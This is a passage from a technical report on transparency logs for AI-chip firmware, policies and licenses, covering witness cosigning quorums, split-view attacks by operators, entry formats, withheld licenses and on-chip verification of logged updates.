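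Recent research has not removed this difficulty. *Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026) observes that every existing defense against split views depends on something outside the log, such as a public bulletin board, a blockchain or a separate gossip network. It presents the first design to replace these with users' own contact lists, though most messages still travel through the suspect server. When a user's key changes, each contact accepts the new key only after a majority of the user's other contacts have confirmed it, so one compromised contact can't get a fake key accepted. Either all users end up with the same checkpoint or an honest user obtains public proof that the operator cheated.

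The guarantee requires everyone to be online in every round, so offline chips would break it. It also fails if the attacker compromises users who are too close together in the network of contacts, which would probably happen in a data center full of chips under one dishonest owner. Kucherenko and colleagues do not regard the protocol as ready for use.

### Witness cosigning

Witnesses make the comparison before anyone relies on a checkpoint. A witness is an independent party that signs a checkpoint only if the checkpoint is consistent with those the witness signed before. This signature is called a cosignature. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, from C2SP, a community project for cryptographic specifications, describes the usual procedure. Suppose a witness last cosigned the six-entry checkpoint and the log now has eight entries.

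1. The operator sends the witness the old size (six), the consistency proof r, s, x and the new signed checkpoint.
2. The witness checks the operator's signature against the public key it holds for this log.
3. It compares the old size with that of the last checkpoint it cosigned for the log. If they differ, it refuses and replies with the right size.
4. It checks the consistency proof. If the log hasn't grown, the two root hashes must be identical.
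5. It saves the new checkpoint and only then returns a cosignature, which includes the time.
6. The operator attaches the cosignatures to the checkpoint and bundles it with an inclusion proof. A chip counts the valid cosignatures from witnesses on its list and accepts the checkpoint if there are at least k of them, the quorum.

In the example, a witness that has cosigned the eight-entry checkpoint shown to the monitors will refuse to cosign the one shown to the chips, because it has the same size but a different root.

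The witness must perform the comparison in step 3 and the save in step 5 as one uninterrupted operation. If two requests overlapped, the one that finished last could overwrite a larger saved size with a smaller one. The witness would then have no record of some entries it had already cosigned, and it could cosign a conflicting version of them.

A witness needs few computing resources because it stores only one checkpoint per log and doesn't read the entries. IPng Networks, a network operator that runs witnesses as a courtesy to other developers, has tested one with 50,000 logs. A foreign government could witness a chip log without seeing any confidential policy, although the log's growth would reveal how many updates the regulator was issuing. Witnesses make sure that the monitors can see a malicious update, but the witnesses can't recognize one themselves.

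### How many witnesses would have to cheat?

Let there be N witnesses, and let chips and monitors both demand k cosignatures. For a split view, the operator needs a set A of k witnesses to cosign the monitors' checkpoint and a set B of k witnesses to cosign the chips' checkpoint. A and B together can't contain more than N witnesses, so

|A ∩ B| = |A| + |B| − |A ∪ B| ≥ 2k − N.

Every witness in the overlap has cosigned two conflicting checkpoints, which an honest witness never does. The operator therefore needs at least 2k − N witnesses that cheat or have lost control of their keys. Meanwhile the log can go on working as long as k witnesses respond, so N − k of them can be offline. For nine witnesses:

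| Quorum (k) | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 |

With a quorum of four, the operator can send the checkpoint it shows monitors to witnesses 1 to 4 and the conflicting checkpoint it shows chips to witnesses 5 to 8. Both checkpoints get a full quorum even though all eight witnesses are honest, because each witness sees only one consistent history. This attack works whenever two quorums can have no witnesses in common, so k must be more than N/2. Above that point, each extra cosignature required means that the operator needs two more dishonest witnesses, but also that one fewer witness can be offline.

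Suppose the log must tolerate any f bad witnesses, whether they sign falsely or refuse to sign. Keeping the log running requires N − k ≥ f, and preventing a split view requires 2k − N ≥ f + 1. The first condition means that k is at most N − f, and substituting this into the second gives N ≥ 3f + 1. A log with nine witnesses can therefore tolerate two bad ones, and a log with ten can tolerate three.

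All of this assumes that chips and monitors use the same list of N witnesses. If chips require c cosignatures and monitors require m, the two sets overlap by at least c + m − N witnesses. With nine witnesses and a chip quorum of six, a monitor that requires only three cosignatures has no guaranteed protection. If the monitor requires eight, at least five witnesses must cheat to show it a different log, compared with three if it requires six. If chips and monitors rely on entirely different witnesses, the operator can show them different logs without any witness cheating.

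#### Monitors that fall behind

An operator can also hide an entry without splitting the tree. The Sigsum design notes (2021) describe an operator that keeps sending a monitor the same old checkpoint, or only occasionally sends a newer one. Everyone else sees later checkpoints, one of which includes the malicious entry, and a chip accepts that entry with a full set of cosignatures. The monitor finds the entry much later or never. Nobody has signed conflicting statements, so there is no misbehavior to prove afterward.

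The notes suggest timestamps as a remedy, and C2SP's protocol now requires one in every cosignature. A witness that has cosigned a newer checkpoint won't cosign an older, smaller one. So if a monitor demands k cosignatures less than an hour old, the operator can hide an entry from it for only about an hour, unless at least 2k − N witnesses cheat. How monitors should obtain these cosignatures is still marked as under discussion in the protocol, which notes that monitors may need more of them than other readers do.

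### From CoSi to the public witness network

Bryan Ford, who proposed witnesses for software updates after the order against Apple, had already helped to design CoSi, a system for thousands of witnesses. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) describes how CoSi arranges witnesses in a tree, where each one combines its own contribution with those from below and passes the result up. The final signature typically takes less than 100 bytes, however many witnesses took part. In the experiments, 8,000 witnesses with a simulated network delay of 200 milliseconds cosigned a statement in about two seconds, and the largest test had 33,000 witnesses. Collecting separate signatures became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses.

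CHAINIAC, a 2017 design by some of the same researchers, applied the idea to software updates. Its witnesses also rebuilt each release from source code before signing it. The releases formed a chain that a device could follow quickly after a long time offline.

Later systems have used far fewer witnesses and simpler methods. In the 2020 Google proposal, each witness signs separately, and the reader decides which signatures matter and counts them. For a chip log with a quorum of six, the cosignatures would take 384 bytes in Ed25519, a common signature scheme. That is half the size of an inclusion proof after the log's first year. C2SP now recommends ML-DSA-44, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, whose signatures are 2,420 bytes each. Six would take about 14.5 kilobytes, which is still small for a file that a chip needs every few months.

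Finding independent witnesses has proved harder. Sigsum built cosigning into its logs from the start and calls it a "proactive gossip protocol". *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes the project's first ready-made set of rules for production use, which names two logs and three witnesses. Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis each run one witness, but Rudberg acknowledges that all three companies have the same parent company. All three are also Swedish, so one country's courts could reach them all. Even if the witnesses had fully independent owners, a quorum of two out of three would let one dishonest witness make a split view possible.

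The Armored Witness is a small open-source device that a volunteer can plug in and leave running. Its own firmware releases go into a transparency log, so it is a working example of firmware logging. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that custodians have fifteen of the devices, but counts the network as one "reputational unit" because Google's TrustFabric team operates it. Together with Sigsum's three witnesses, that makes eighteen, but a reader who relied on them would be trusting only one team at Google and one Swedish parent company.

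A newer effort, the public witness network, tries to bring in more operators. It maintains lists of logs that need witnesses, which participating witnesses download automatically. Most of the witnesses it offers are for testing. Google runs one witness for development and one for staging, the last stage of testing before full service, and is still preparing its production witness. IPng Networks also has a test witness and a staging witness, with no launch date for its production witness. Valsorda's company, Geomys, has a single staging witness. *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns of likely bugs and says the witness shares a machine with the company's production certificate logs and keeps its keys in ordinary software. A regulator that started a chip log today could use these witnesses for a trial but would have to recruit its own for real use.

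Better hardware could reduce the damage when hackers break into a witness. Möller (2025) built a prototype for log operators on a USB security device, described in *Exploring transparency apps for the Tillitis TKey*. The device stores the last tree it signed and signs a new one only if given a valid consistency proof, so even someone who has taken over the attached computer can't use the key for a split view. Each signature takes about 0.7 seconds. A version for witnesses does not exist yet. The protection fails if someone opens the device, copies its memory and restores the copy later, which the witness's owner or a government with a warrant might be able to do.

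### Who could witness a chip log?

A rival chip maker would be a natural choice of witness. AMD and Intel already know how to guard signing keys, and they would profit from exposing a secret update at Nvidia. But all three companies need export licenses from the American government and might not want to offend it. Cloud companies buy huge numbers of chips and would want to know about any policy aimed at them, but they would be less reliable if the secret update gave them an exemption. Universities have no direct stake in chip sales and could run a witness on a cheap server, though they may be worse at keeping it online and secure for many years.

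Suppose a log has nine witnesses, three from each of these groups, all of them American, and a quorum of six. A thief or a corrupt employee who wanted a split view would have to compromise at least three separate organizations. The American government would need only three secret orders, plus control of the log itself, which it would already have if its own regulator ran the log. Against that government, the nine witnesses might offer little more protection than one. (They would offer some. Each order adds people who could leak it or fight it in court, and the Apple case never settled whether a court can make a company sign something against its will.)

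Witnesses in other countries don't have to obey American orders, and a rival state has the strongest motive to expose a secret American policy. Under a six-of-nine rule, designers would have to allow each country at most two witnesses to protect against any single government, so the nine witnesses would have to come from at least five countries. Two allied governments with two witnesses each could still produce a split view together.

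Grouping the witnesses works better than a plain six-of-nine rule. Suppose three of the nine witnesses are from the United States and its allies, three from China and its partners, and three from countries outside both blocs, and a checkpoint needs at least two cosignatures from each group. The total is still six, but any two pairs chosen from the same three witnesses share at least one member, so a split view now requires a dishonest witness in every group. A government that controlled all three witnesses in its own bloc could create a split view alone under the six-of-nine rule, but not under this one. Sigsum's rules can already express this arrangement, since they place witnesses in nested groups, each with its own threshold.

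The drawback is that any bloc can stop the log by withdrawing two witnesses. If chips need a freshly logged license every three months, they would then begin to lock as their licenses ran out. A bloc could use that threat as blackmail, the same problem that Aarne and Petrie found with joint approval of updates. A boycott would at least be public, because everyone could see whose cosignatures were missing.

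## What would be recorded for each firmware image, policy and license?

Witnesses can make sure that everyone reads the same entries, but monitors can object to an entry only if it contains a claim that could be false.

The smallest useful entry is a signed hash. In Sigsum's *Claimant model*, a publisher who logs a signed hash is claiming that the data has this hash and that nobody else produced it. Only the publisher can check this claim. If a chip maker's log contained 400 signed hashes, the maker could detect a stolen key by looking for hashes it didn't recognize, but an outsider would see only 400 random-looking numbers. If the maker itself had signed a covert image, only the maker could identify that image's hash.

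Sigsum's *Use-case specific claimant models* describes a stronger claim, that the hash belongs to a reproducible build and that the source is in a particular repository. A reproducible build gives exactly the same file every time someone repeats it. Anyone can therefore check the claim by fetching the source, rebuilding the file and comparing hashes. If the source is missing or the hashes differ, the claim is false.

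Google's *Claimant Model*, a general method for designing such systems, has three requirements. The party making a claim must sign it, readers must be able to work out the claim from the signed statement alone, and the claim must be falsifiable. If a claim has several parts, somebody must be able to check each one. In Google's example, a number comes with the claim that it is prime and that only one person received it. Anyone can test whether the number is prime, but checking that only one person received it requires knowing what everyone else received.

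A firmware claim likewise has several parts. In Google's *Firmware Transparency demo design*, the maker claims that an image has a certain hash, that it is the only image for its combination of device, class and version, and that it works correctly and has no known weaknesses. Google TrustFabric's *The Claimant Model* describes who would check these claims for an imaginary phone company. The company's security team compares hashes with its own release records and looks for repeated version numbers, while an outside security firm analyzes the update for malware. The outside firm has the hardest job, because it can disprove the claim by finding one flaw but can't prove it, even after years of finding none.

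The maker of a hypothetical AI chip, the K7, could claim, "We built this image from this source for all K7 chips." An outsider could disprove this by rebuilding the image and getting a different hash, or by finding a K7 whose owner received a different image under the same version number.

### Google's endorsements

Google (2023) calls a signed statement of this kind an endorsement and introduced the method for Project Oak, its research on processing private data on remote servers. The Oak team can sign an endorsement for a new release only if the record of how it was built passes a set of checks. Before a user's device sends any data, it verifies the endorsement's signature and inclusion proof. It also checks that the endorsement and the server's attestation refer to the same program.

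Binder, in *Binary Transparency via Endorsements*, generalizes this. The developer signs an endorsement, a statement that has an expiry date and makes falsifiable claims about the program, then records the signature in Rekor, a public log. Binder requires a clear process for disproving each claim. The claim "This firmware never reads the chip's ID" would meet that requirement if outsiders had the source code, but "This firmware is secure" would not. The expiry date is useful because claims can become outdated. An image with no known weaknesses in March may have one by June, and the developer can then decline to renew its endorsement.

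Laurie, Santoro and colleagues (2026), in *A Standard for Claiming Transparency and Falsifiability*, a draft by Google employees that the IETF has not adopted, rank the evidence behind such claims on five levels:

| Level | Evidence | What outsiders could do with a chip's firmware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hash in a public log that witnesses can check | Notice an extra or unexpected image |
| 2 | Level 1, plus a place to run the program | Test its behavior without the source |
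| 3 | Public source code for the released version | Read the code, but not confirm that the image came from it |
| 4 | Level 3, plus a repeatable build and a signed record of it | Rebuild the image and compare hashes |
| 5 | Machine-checked proof about the protocol or the code | Confirm that particular properties hold |

A system is rated at the level of its weakest part, so open-source firmware at level 4 would not raise the rating of a chip whose security processor was at level 1. The definitions explicitly require a log entry only at levels 1 and 2. A maker could therefore publish the source and a repeatable build of its ordinary firmware and still sign a secret second image. To prevent this, a chip log would have to require an entry at every level.

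Endorsements have been harder to check in practice. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) is a review by the security firm NCC Group of Google's system for processing private phone data with AI. In the demonstration the reviewers received, the settings apparently listed no required claims, so the checking tool accepted endorsements without checking what they claimed. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the log included separate configuration packages, which might contain security settings. A chip log that covered firmware but not policies would have the same gap. Auditors needed access to Google's internal systems, although Google said its method was still in development.

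Anderson and colleagues also found a small flaw that designers of a chip log could easily repeat. One recipe joined three fields with spaces and hashed the result, so "alice bob" followed by "charlie" gave the same hash as "alice" followed by "bob charlie". They thought this did little harm where they found it. In a chip log, version "2" of model "K7 1" and version "1 2" of model "K7" would both become "K7 1 2", so one entry could pass as a claim about either product. Recording the length of each field prevents this.

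### A general standard for entries

In June 2026 the IETF published RFC 9943, a general architecture for logging claims about products. Its name is usually shortened to SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, describe three main components:

1. **A signed statement** contains a claim and a header that identifies the issuer and the product. The claim can take any form, and the issuer may encrypt it or submit only the hash of a file that is too large or sensitive to share.
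2. **A registration policy** is the set of rules that the log applies before it accepts a statement. (It has nothing to do with the policies that chips enforce.) The log must always check the issuer's signature, and its operator can add other rules. The log must publish these rules as entries of its own and provide enough information for auditors to repeat each check.
3. **A receipt** is the log's signed proof that it has registered the statement. It must support inclusion proofs, and readers can verify it offline. The RFC's sample receipt is for the last of eight entries and contains three hashes, just as a proof for d7 would in the eight-entry tree.

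A chip log's registration policy could reject a firmware entry with no stated scope, or a second image for the same model and version. The fields used for these checks would have to be in the readable header, because the log can't check encrypted claims.

Birkholz and colleagues warn that registering a statement proves only that the issuer made it, not that it is true, and that entries may be logged in a different order from the one in which they were signed. For example, a regulator could sign a policy in January and log it in June. To prevent backdating, the log could require each policy to include a start date and reject any policy whose start date has already passed.

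If someone steals the key with which a log signs receipts, the RFC lets the operator roll the log back to a point before the theft. This provision fits a chip log badly because witnesses would refuse to cosign the shortened log. The operator of a chip log would instead have to freeze the existing log and start a new one.

### Three sample entries

These entries are illustrations, and all the names and values are invented. Each would also have its issuer's signature.

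```
ILLUSTRATION 1: FIRMWARE
issuer       Example Chips
hash         9c41...e07b
model        K7
version      12
scope        all K7 chips
available    to every owner by March 15, 2027
source       code version 5d20...a913, build recipe 8
```

```
ILLUSTRATION 2: POLICY
issuer       Example Regulator
hash         27fa...06cd
version      5
scope        all K7 chips
start        April 1, 2027
end          June 30, 2027
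approvers    A, B and C (signatures attached)
```

```
ILLUSTRATION 3: LICENSE
issuer       Example Regulator
chip         H(chip ID ‖ r) = b3e8...417a
license ID   9
allowance    1.6 × 10^16 clock cycles
```

The license's allowance would last about three months on a chip running at two billion cycles a second. The entry contains a blinded form of the chip's ID, made by hashing the ID with r, a long random number that only the regulator and the chip's owner know. If the ID were hashed alone, anyone could hash all three million serial numbers in seconds and look for a match. The owner can recompute the hash to find its own entries.

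In this version, r stays the same for the life of the chip, so monitors can follow one chip's licenses without knowing whose chip it is. If the license ID jumped from 9 to the highest possible number, monitors would recognize the sabotage described earlier, which prevents a chip from ever accepting another license.

### What the scope field exposes

Suppose Example Chips wants to give one customer a special image that leaks data, and that K7 chips accept only logged firmware. It could fill in the entry in three ways:

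- It could tell the truth and give the scope as "chips 40,000 to 49,999". Everyone would then see a targeted update. The maker might have an honest reason for one, such as a fault in a single batch, but it would have to explain itself.
- It could log the image as version 12 for all K7 chips. The log would then contain two hashes for the same model and version, which any monitor could spot and the registration policy could forbid.
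- It could log the image as version 13 for all K7 chips and send it only to its target. Once the availability date had passed, any other K7 owner could request version 13. If the maker refused, its claim would be false. If it agreed, engineers at other companies could examine the spyware.

The availability date matters in the last case because makers often release updates gradually. Without a date, the maker could keep claiming indefinitely that everyone else would get the update later.

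Google makes a similar promise about its Android apps. *Evolving Verifiable Trust* states that if an app signed by Google and released after May 1, 2026 is not in the log, Google did not intend to release it, so a "one-off" version would be detectable. A user who finds an unlogged app has good evidence that something went wrong. If a one-off version were logged, someone would have to notice that it differed from what other people received.

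A scope field cannot show whether the file itself singles out particular chips. Firmware with the accurate scope "all K7 chips" could contain a list of chip IDs to treat differently, just as the doctored ASUS tool contained a list of addresses. Only someone who analyzed the image would find the list.

For policies, the dates and approvers are as informative as the scope. In the secret-extension case, A kept its chips on version 7 while B and C moved to the stricter version 8. If chips accepted only logged extensions, A would have to publish an entry showing version 7, a later end date and only its own signature, and B and C would see it. The scope field would help less if a bloc throttled the chip model a rival mostly used. The bloc could truthfully log its policy as applying to "all R2 chips", and a reader would need to know who owned those chips to understand the effect.

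#### Licenses are always targeted

Every license is for a single chip, so a scope field would reveal nothing, but monitors could compare licenses. If most K7 chips received an allowance of three months and 2,000 received only six days, monitors could see that the regulator was treating somebody differently. Blinding would hide the customer's identity from the public, but the customer could still see that its own allowance was unusual. An owner might also find a license it had never requested, much as Google can find certificates it never requested. If the regulator reported three million chips in lawful use but the log contained licenses for 3.1 million, it would have to account for the other 100,000. They might be smuggled chips whose new owners had bribed an official or stolen the regulator's key.

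### Licenses that never arrive

A regulator can shut down a chip without signing anything, by no longer issuing licenses for it. Petrie presents this as an advantage of licensing, because the regulator can do it when it discovers a danger. But the regulator can also disable one company's chips this way without creating a log entry.

Birkholz and colleagues recommend that readers reject statements without a receipt from a log they trust. This deals with an issuer that signs something and hides it, but it doesn't help when an issuer withholds a license, because there is no statement to reject.

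One possible remedy is to log the requests as well. Petrie's design has a variant that provides a starting point, for chips with no secure memory in which to record used licenses. Each time such a chip starts up, it generates a request containing random data, and the owner sends this to the regulator to sign. A logged version could work as follows:

1. The chip signs a request with its blinded ID, a request number and the ID of its last license.
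2. The owner submits the request to the log and receives an inclusion proof.
3. Within 14 days, the regulator must log either a license or a signed refusal with a reason. The answer includes the request number.
4. After 14 days, monitors publish a list of unanswered requests.

To confirm that an answer is missing, a monitor has to read every entry from the request up to the first checkpoint that witnesses cosigned after the deadline, because an inclusion proof can only show that an entry is present. The times in the cosignatures show that the deadline has passed, so the monitor doesn't have to trust the regulator's clock.

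This would expose a regulator that ignored requests, but a more determined one could withhold licenses in other ways. If the regulator ran the log, it could refuse to record a request, so the log would show no unanswered request. SCITT allows an issuer to register one statement in several logs, so owners could also submit their requests to logs in other countries. The regulator could instead grant a license for a single clock cycle, so the rules would have to count anything below a published minimum as a refusal. It could also log the hash of a proper license and never deliver the file. If the entry contained the whole license, encrypted for the owner, the owner could retrieve it from any copy of the log.

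The log could not stop the regulator from answering "under review" every time. The chip would still run out of cycles and halt, but the owner would at least have dated evidence of the refusal to show a court or a journalist.

The regulator's deadline for answering also has to suit the length of the license. An owner whose chips run on three-month licenses must apply at least two weeks before they expire, or the chips could halt before anyone can see that the regulator has missed the deadline. If the regulator answers early, the owner holds two licenses at once. Petrie warns against such stockpiling because it lets chips keep running after a regulator has decided to stop them. He suggests that regulators might require evidence that old licenses have been used before issuing new ones, but that rule would conflict with the need to apply early. With Petrie's six-day licenses, a 14-day deadline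 would be useless, and the regulator would have to answer within a few days.

#### What logging requests would cost

Logging one request and one answer per license would double the number of entries for three million chips. The last row in this table assumes that every chip uses Petrie's start-up variant and restarts once a day.

| What the log records | Entries in the first year | Largest inclusion proof after one year |
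|---|---|---|
| Four licenses per chip, no requests | 12 million | 24 hashes, 768 bytes |
| Four requests and answers per chip | 24 million | 25 hashes, 800 bytes |
| 63 requests and answers per chip | 378 million | 29 hashes, 928 bytes |
| A request and an answer every day | 2.19 billion | 32 hashes, 1,024 bytes |

The proofs stay small, but monitors have to download more. If every entry had one ML-DSA-44 signature, the quantum-resistant type, the signatures alone would take up about 58 gigabytes a year in the second row and 5.3 terabytes in the last. Ed25519 signatures would take up about 1.5 gigabytes a year in the second row.

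Owners could reduce the number of entries by applying for many chips at once. A company with 10,000 chips could log a single root hash covering all its requests, and the regulator could answer with a root hash covering its licenses and refusals. If 300 owners did this four times a year, the log would gain 2,400 entries a year. But if the regulator refused 50 of the 10,000 chips, outsiders couldn't see that unless the company revealed the refusals and their inclusion proofs.

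The loss of privacy is a more serious drawback. Birkholz and colleagues note that even a log containing only hashes can reveal information when someone combines it with other records. If 20,000 new blinded IDs appeared in one hour, a competitor could infer that somebody had opened a data center of about that size. Because licenses are measured in clock cycles, busy chips would apply for new licenses sooner than idle ones, so the log would also show how heavily the data center was being used. Owners could hide some of this by applying in the same week of each quarter, but the regulator would then have to grant enough cycles to last the busiest chips the whole quarter.

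A logged refusal could also warn smugglers that the regulator had noticed a chip while the chip still had two weeks of cycles left, enough time to sell it or try to tamper with it.

A lawful customer that wanted to protest a refusal would have to give up some privacy. To prove that the refusal concerned its own chip, it would have to reveal the chip's ID and r. Because r never changes, anyone could then look up every request and license ever recorded for that chip.

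## How would a chip, or someone checking it, reject an update that was never logged?

Logging updates achieves little if chips will also run unlogged ones. The weakest safeguard is the maker's promise to log everything it signs. In a remote check, someone outside the chip reads its attestation and rejects the chip if its firmware isn't in the log. In an on-chip check, the chip itself rejects any unlogged update before loading it.

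| | Who rejects an unlogged update | What happens on a victim's chip | What happens on a cheating owner's chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's promise | Nobody | The update runs, and the owner may later find that it isn't in the log | The update runs |
| Remote check | Whoever reads the attestation | The update runs, but the chip fails its next check | The update runs on any chip that the owner keeps from answering |
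| On-chip check | The chip | The update doesn't run | The update doesn't run |

A promise to log every update is still useful, because an unlogged update then proves that somebody broke the promise. Google has made such a promise for its Android apps. But someone has to check devices for unlogged updates. Custodians of the Armored Witness, a small device that cosigns checkpoints, have a program for this. According to *Device Firmware Verification Tool*, the program puts the device into recovery mode, copies out the three pieces of firmware with their log proofs, and checks each one. The victim of a secret update might run a program like that, but an owner who had arranged the update would not.

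### What Nvidia's attestation checks now

Nvidia's data center GPUs already produce attestations that a remote checker could compare with a log. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), from IBM and Ohio State University, explain in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* that secure boot isn't enough because it establishes only that the firmware is signed, not that it is free of flaws or that Nvidia hasn't since revoked it. A customer who rents a GPU in someone else's data center can use attestation to check its firmware and settings before sending it any data.

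The group's later paper, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), reconstructs the procedure for the H100:

1. The checker collects the GPU's chain of certificates, verifies it against its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate, and asks an Nvidia server whether any of the certificates have been revoked.
2. The GPU sends a signed report with 64 records, each containing the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. The report also identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the graphics card.
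3. The checker downloads the reference values for those versions from Nvidia and verifies Nvidia's signature on them.
4. It compares the records with the reference values. If any record doesn't match, the GPU fails.

The GPU combines a secret fixed in its hardware with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs the report. Altering the firmware changes the key, which makes it hard to pass the altered firmware off as the original. This offers less protection against Nvidia, which certifies the GPUs' identities and could certify a fake one.

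A customer can run the comparison on its own machines or send the report to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues at Intel and Nvidia describe how this service fetches the reference values, makes the comparison and returns the result as a signed token. Nvidia runs the service in a secure enclave that can itself produce an attestation. Using another company's service doesn't necessarily provide an independent check, because Intel's attestation service forwards GPU reports to Nvidia's and issues no token if Nvidia's is down.

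The checks cover the VBIOS, hardware settings and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU at start-up, but not the driver itself, which runs on the host computer's main processor. In a forum thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported that a GPU still passed after they loaded a modified driver. The reply explained that Nvidia's attestation doesn't check the driver directly, so the customer has to verify it through the main processor's attestation. A log of GPU firmware would miss a covert change to the driver unless it covered drivers too.

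### A directory is not a log

The reference values come from Nvidia's Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) Service, which Nvidia describes as a centralized repository that it maintains. A page on the IETF's wiki shows what the service returned in April 2025. One request returned a list of firmware identifiers for GPUs, network cards and switches. A second request, for one network card's firmware, returned a signed manifest, its hash and the date of its last update, but no inclusion proof or checkpoint.

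Suppose Example Chips, the imaginary maker of the K7, ran a service like this. On Monday it signs a K7 image that leaks data and adds a manifest with the image's hash to the directory. One customer's checker downloads the manifest and approves chips running that image. On Friday the company deletes the manifest. Anyone who downloads the list on Saturday sees no sign of it, because the directory keeps no history. If the customer kept a copy of the manifest, the signature would show that Example Chips issued it, but not that the company hid it from everyone else.

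The company might not have to show the manifest publicly for those few days. Nvidia's privacy notice says that it collects the IP addresses and unique GPU identities of users of its attestation service. A server with that information could return an extra manifest to only one customer, though there is no sign that Nvidia has done this. If the manifests were in a witnessed log instead, deleting one would break the next consistency proof, and showing one to a single customer would require a split view and several dishonest witnesses.

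A remote check against a log would need no new chips and perhaps no help from Nvidia. Nvidia's *GPU Evidence Verification* describes a checker that customers can run locally with reference values they supply. A university could download and log every manifest from the RIM Service each day, and customers could then supply their checkers only with logged manifests. If Nvidia gave one customer a special manifest, that customer's checker would reject it until somebody logged it. New releases would also fail until the university's next download, so customers would have to delay updates by a day.

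Nvidia doesn't appear to run a public append-only log of its GPU firmware. Nvidia's release notes for its RIM Service, from the launch in August 2023 to version 2.7 in August 2025, mention faster responses, new file formats and access keys, but no log. It is unclear whether AMD or Intel logs the firmware of its AI accelerators. Google's Private AI Compute uses what Google calls a hardened version of its AI chip, the TPU, but it is unclear whether the transparency log that NCC Group reviewed covers the TPU's firmware.

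Two other projects come close. Microsoft says its public signing ledger works for firmware and hardware components, but this doesn't show that any AI chip's firmware is in it. Apple is extending its private AI service to Google's data centers, and the service's client devices already refuse servers running unlogged software. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* promises to publish all binaries for inspection, and Google Cloud says the servers use Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. If "all binaries" included the GPUs' firmware, that would be an important precedent, but Apple may mean only the software it approves itself.

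### A device that refuses unlogged firmware

*Firmware Transparency* (2025) describes Google's small demonstration of the on-chip check. The maker's program submits a signed manifest to the log, waits until the log has included it, and then writes an update package containing the firmware image and a "proof bundle" (the manifest, an inclusion proof and a checkpoint). An installation program on the owner's computer checks the package's contents and requests a consistency proof from the log between the device's last checkpoint and the new one. It then stores the bundle beside the firmware, and the device checks the bundle again every time it starts.

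The instructions have the reader play a hacker who can write to the device's storage:

- The hacker replaces the firmware with a malicious image. At start-up the device hashes the image, gets a different value from the one in the manifest, and refuses to run it.
- The hacker puts the new hash in the manifest. The maker's signature no longer matches, so the device refuses again.
- The hacker steals the maker's key and signs the altered manifest. A device with ordinary secure boot would now run the image. This one calculates a root hash from the inclusion proof, finds that it differs from the root in the checkpoint, and still refuses.
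- The hacker breaks into the maker's offices and logs the malicious image. The resulting package is valid, but a monitor reports the new entry within moments.

The monitor in the last step detects the malware by finding the word "H4x0r3d" in the image. Real malware would not contain such a label, so the demonstration shows only that the image becomes visible. The maker could still notice a release it did not make.

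Without witnesses, an operator could show the device a private version of the log, so logged firmware could still be a covert targeted attack. Witnesses are optional in the demonstration, which makes the instructions' conclusion that logging rules out such an attack slightly too strong. To prevent one, a chip would have to require witness cosignatures.

### The package for an AI chip

Here is an invented package for a K7, using a log that already contains a year of licenses for three million chips:

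```
ILLUSTRATION: UPDATE PACKAGE
image             K7 firmware, version 13
entry             hash, model, version, scope; signed by Example Chips
inclusion proof   position in the log and 24 hashes
checkpoint        size, root hash; signed by the log
cosignatures      6, each with a time
```

Before installing the image, the chip would:

1. hash the image and compare the result with the hash in the entry,
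2. check the maker's signature on the entry,
3. confirm that the entry's model and scope include this chip and that the version number isn't below the rollback counter,
4. hash the entry, combine it with the 24 hashes in the proof, and compare the result with the root in the checkpoint,
5. check the log's name and its signature on the checkpoint,
6. count the valid cosignatures from witnesses on its own list and stop if there are fewer than six.

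The process for a policy or license is the same, except that the regulator or a group of approvers signs the entry.

Ordinary secure boot already hashes the image and checks one signature. The log adds 25 short hash calculations and seven more signature checks, which should take well under a second. The chip has to store the maker's public key, the log's key and name, the keys of all nine witnesses, the quorum and the rollback counter. The eleven keys take up 352 bytes in Ed25519. In ML-DSA-44, the quantum-resistant scheme, they take up about 14 kilobytes, which is a lot for permanent memory on a chip. The designers could instead store a 32-byte hash of the key list and include the list itself in every package.

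The hashes and the seven extra signatures add about 1.2 kilobytes to the package with Ed25519, or about 18 kilobytes with ML-DSA-44. For comparison, the sample firmware image was 13 megabytes when Google's team adapted its demonstration to the USB Armory, a computer the size of a USB stick.

The chip could skip the consistency proof that Google's installation program requests. That proof has to start from the last checkpoint the device received, so a maker would need to prepare different proofs for chips with different last checkpoints. Witnesses already check consistency before they cosign, so every K7 can use the same package if the chips rely on them.

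The rollback counter is still necessary because an old release with a known flaw was properly logged, and its proof stays valid forever. The start-up checks in Google's demonstration would accept that release if it were presented with its original bundle.

#### Chips without a network connection

Everything the chip needs to check an update is either in the package or already in its memory, so an owner can carry the package into an isolated data center on a USB drive. The person carrying the drive can't forge the proof, so the check doesn't depend on their honesty.

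So the on-chip check works in the secret-extension case even if approver A hides its data center and ignores every attestation request.

An offline chip can't verify that a checkpoint is the latest. The times in the cosignatures show when the update was public, but the maker may have withdrawn it since. Short-lived licenses reduce this problem because the owner must keep giving the chip new packages, and each one can raise the minimum firmware version.

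### When keys change

An AI chip may outlast the keys it was sold with. The Armored Witness has its log's name and public key built into its bootloader, the program that starts the rest of its firmware, according to transparency-dev's *armored-witness-boot* (2024). Changing the log's key therefore requires a new bootloader. Google's demonstration has a simpler solution. Its installation program rejects firmware from an unfamiliar log unless the user adds the option "--force". On an AI chip, an option like that would let a cheating owner switch to a private log.

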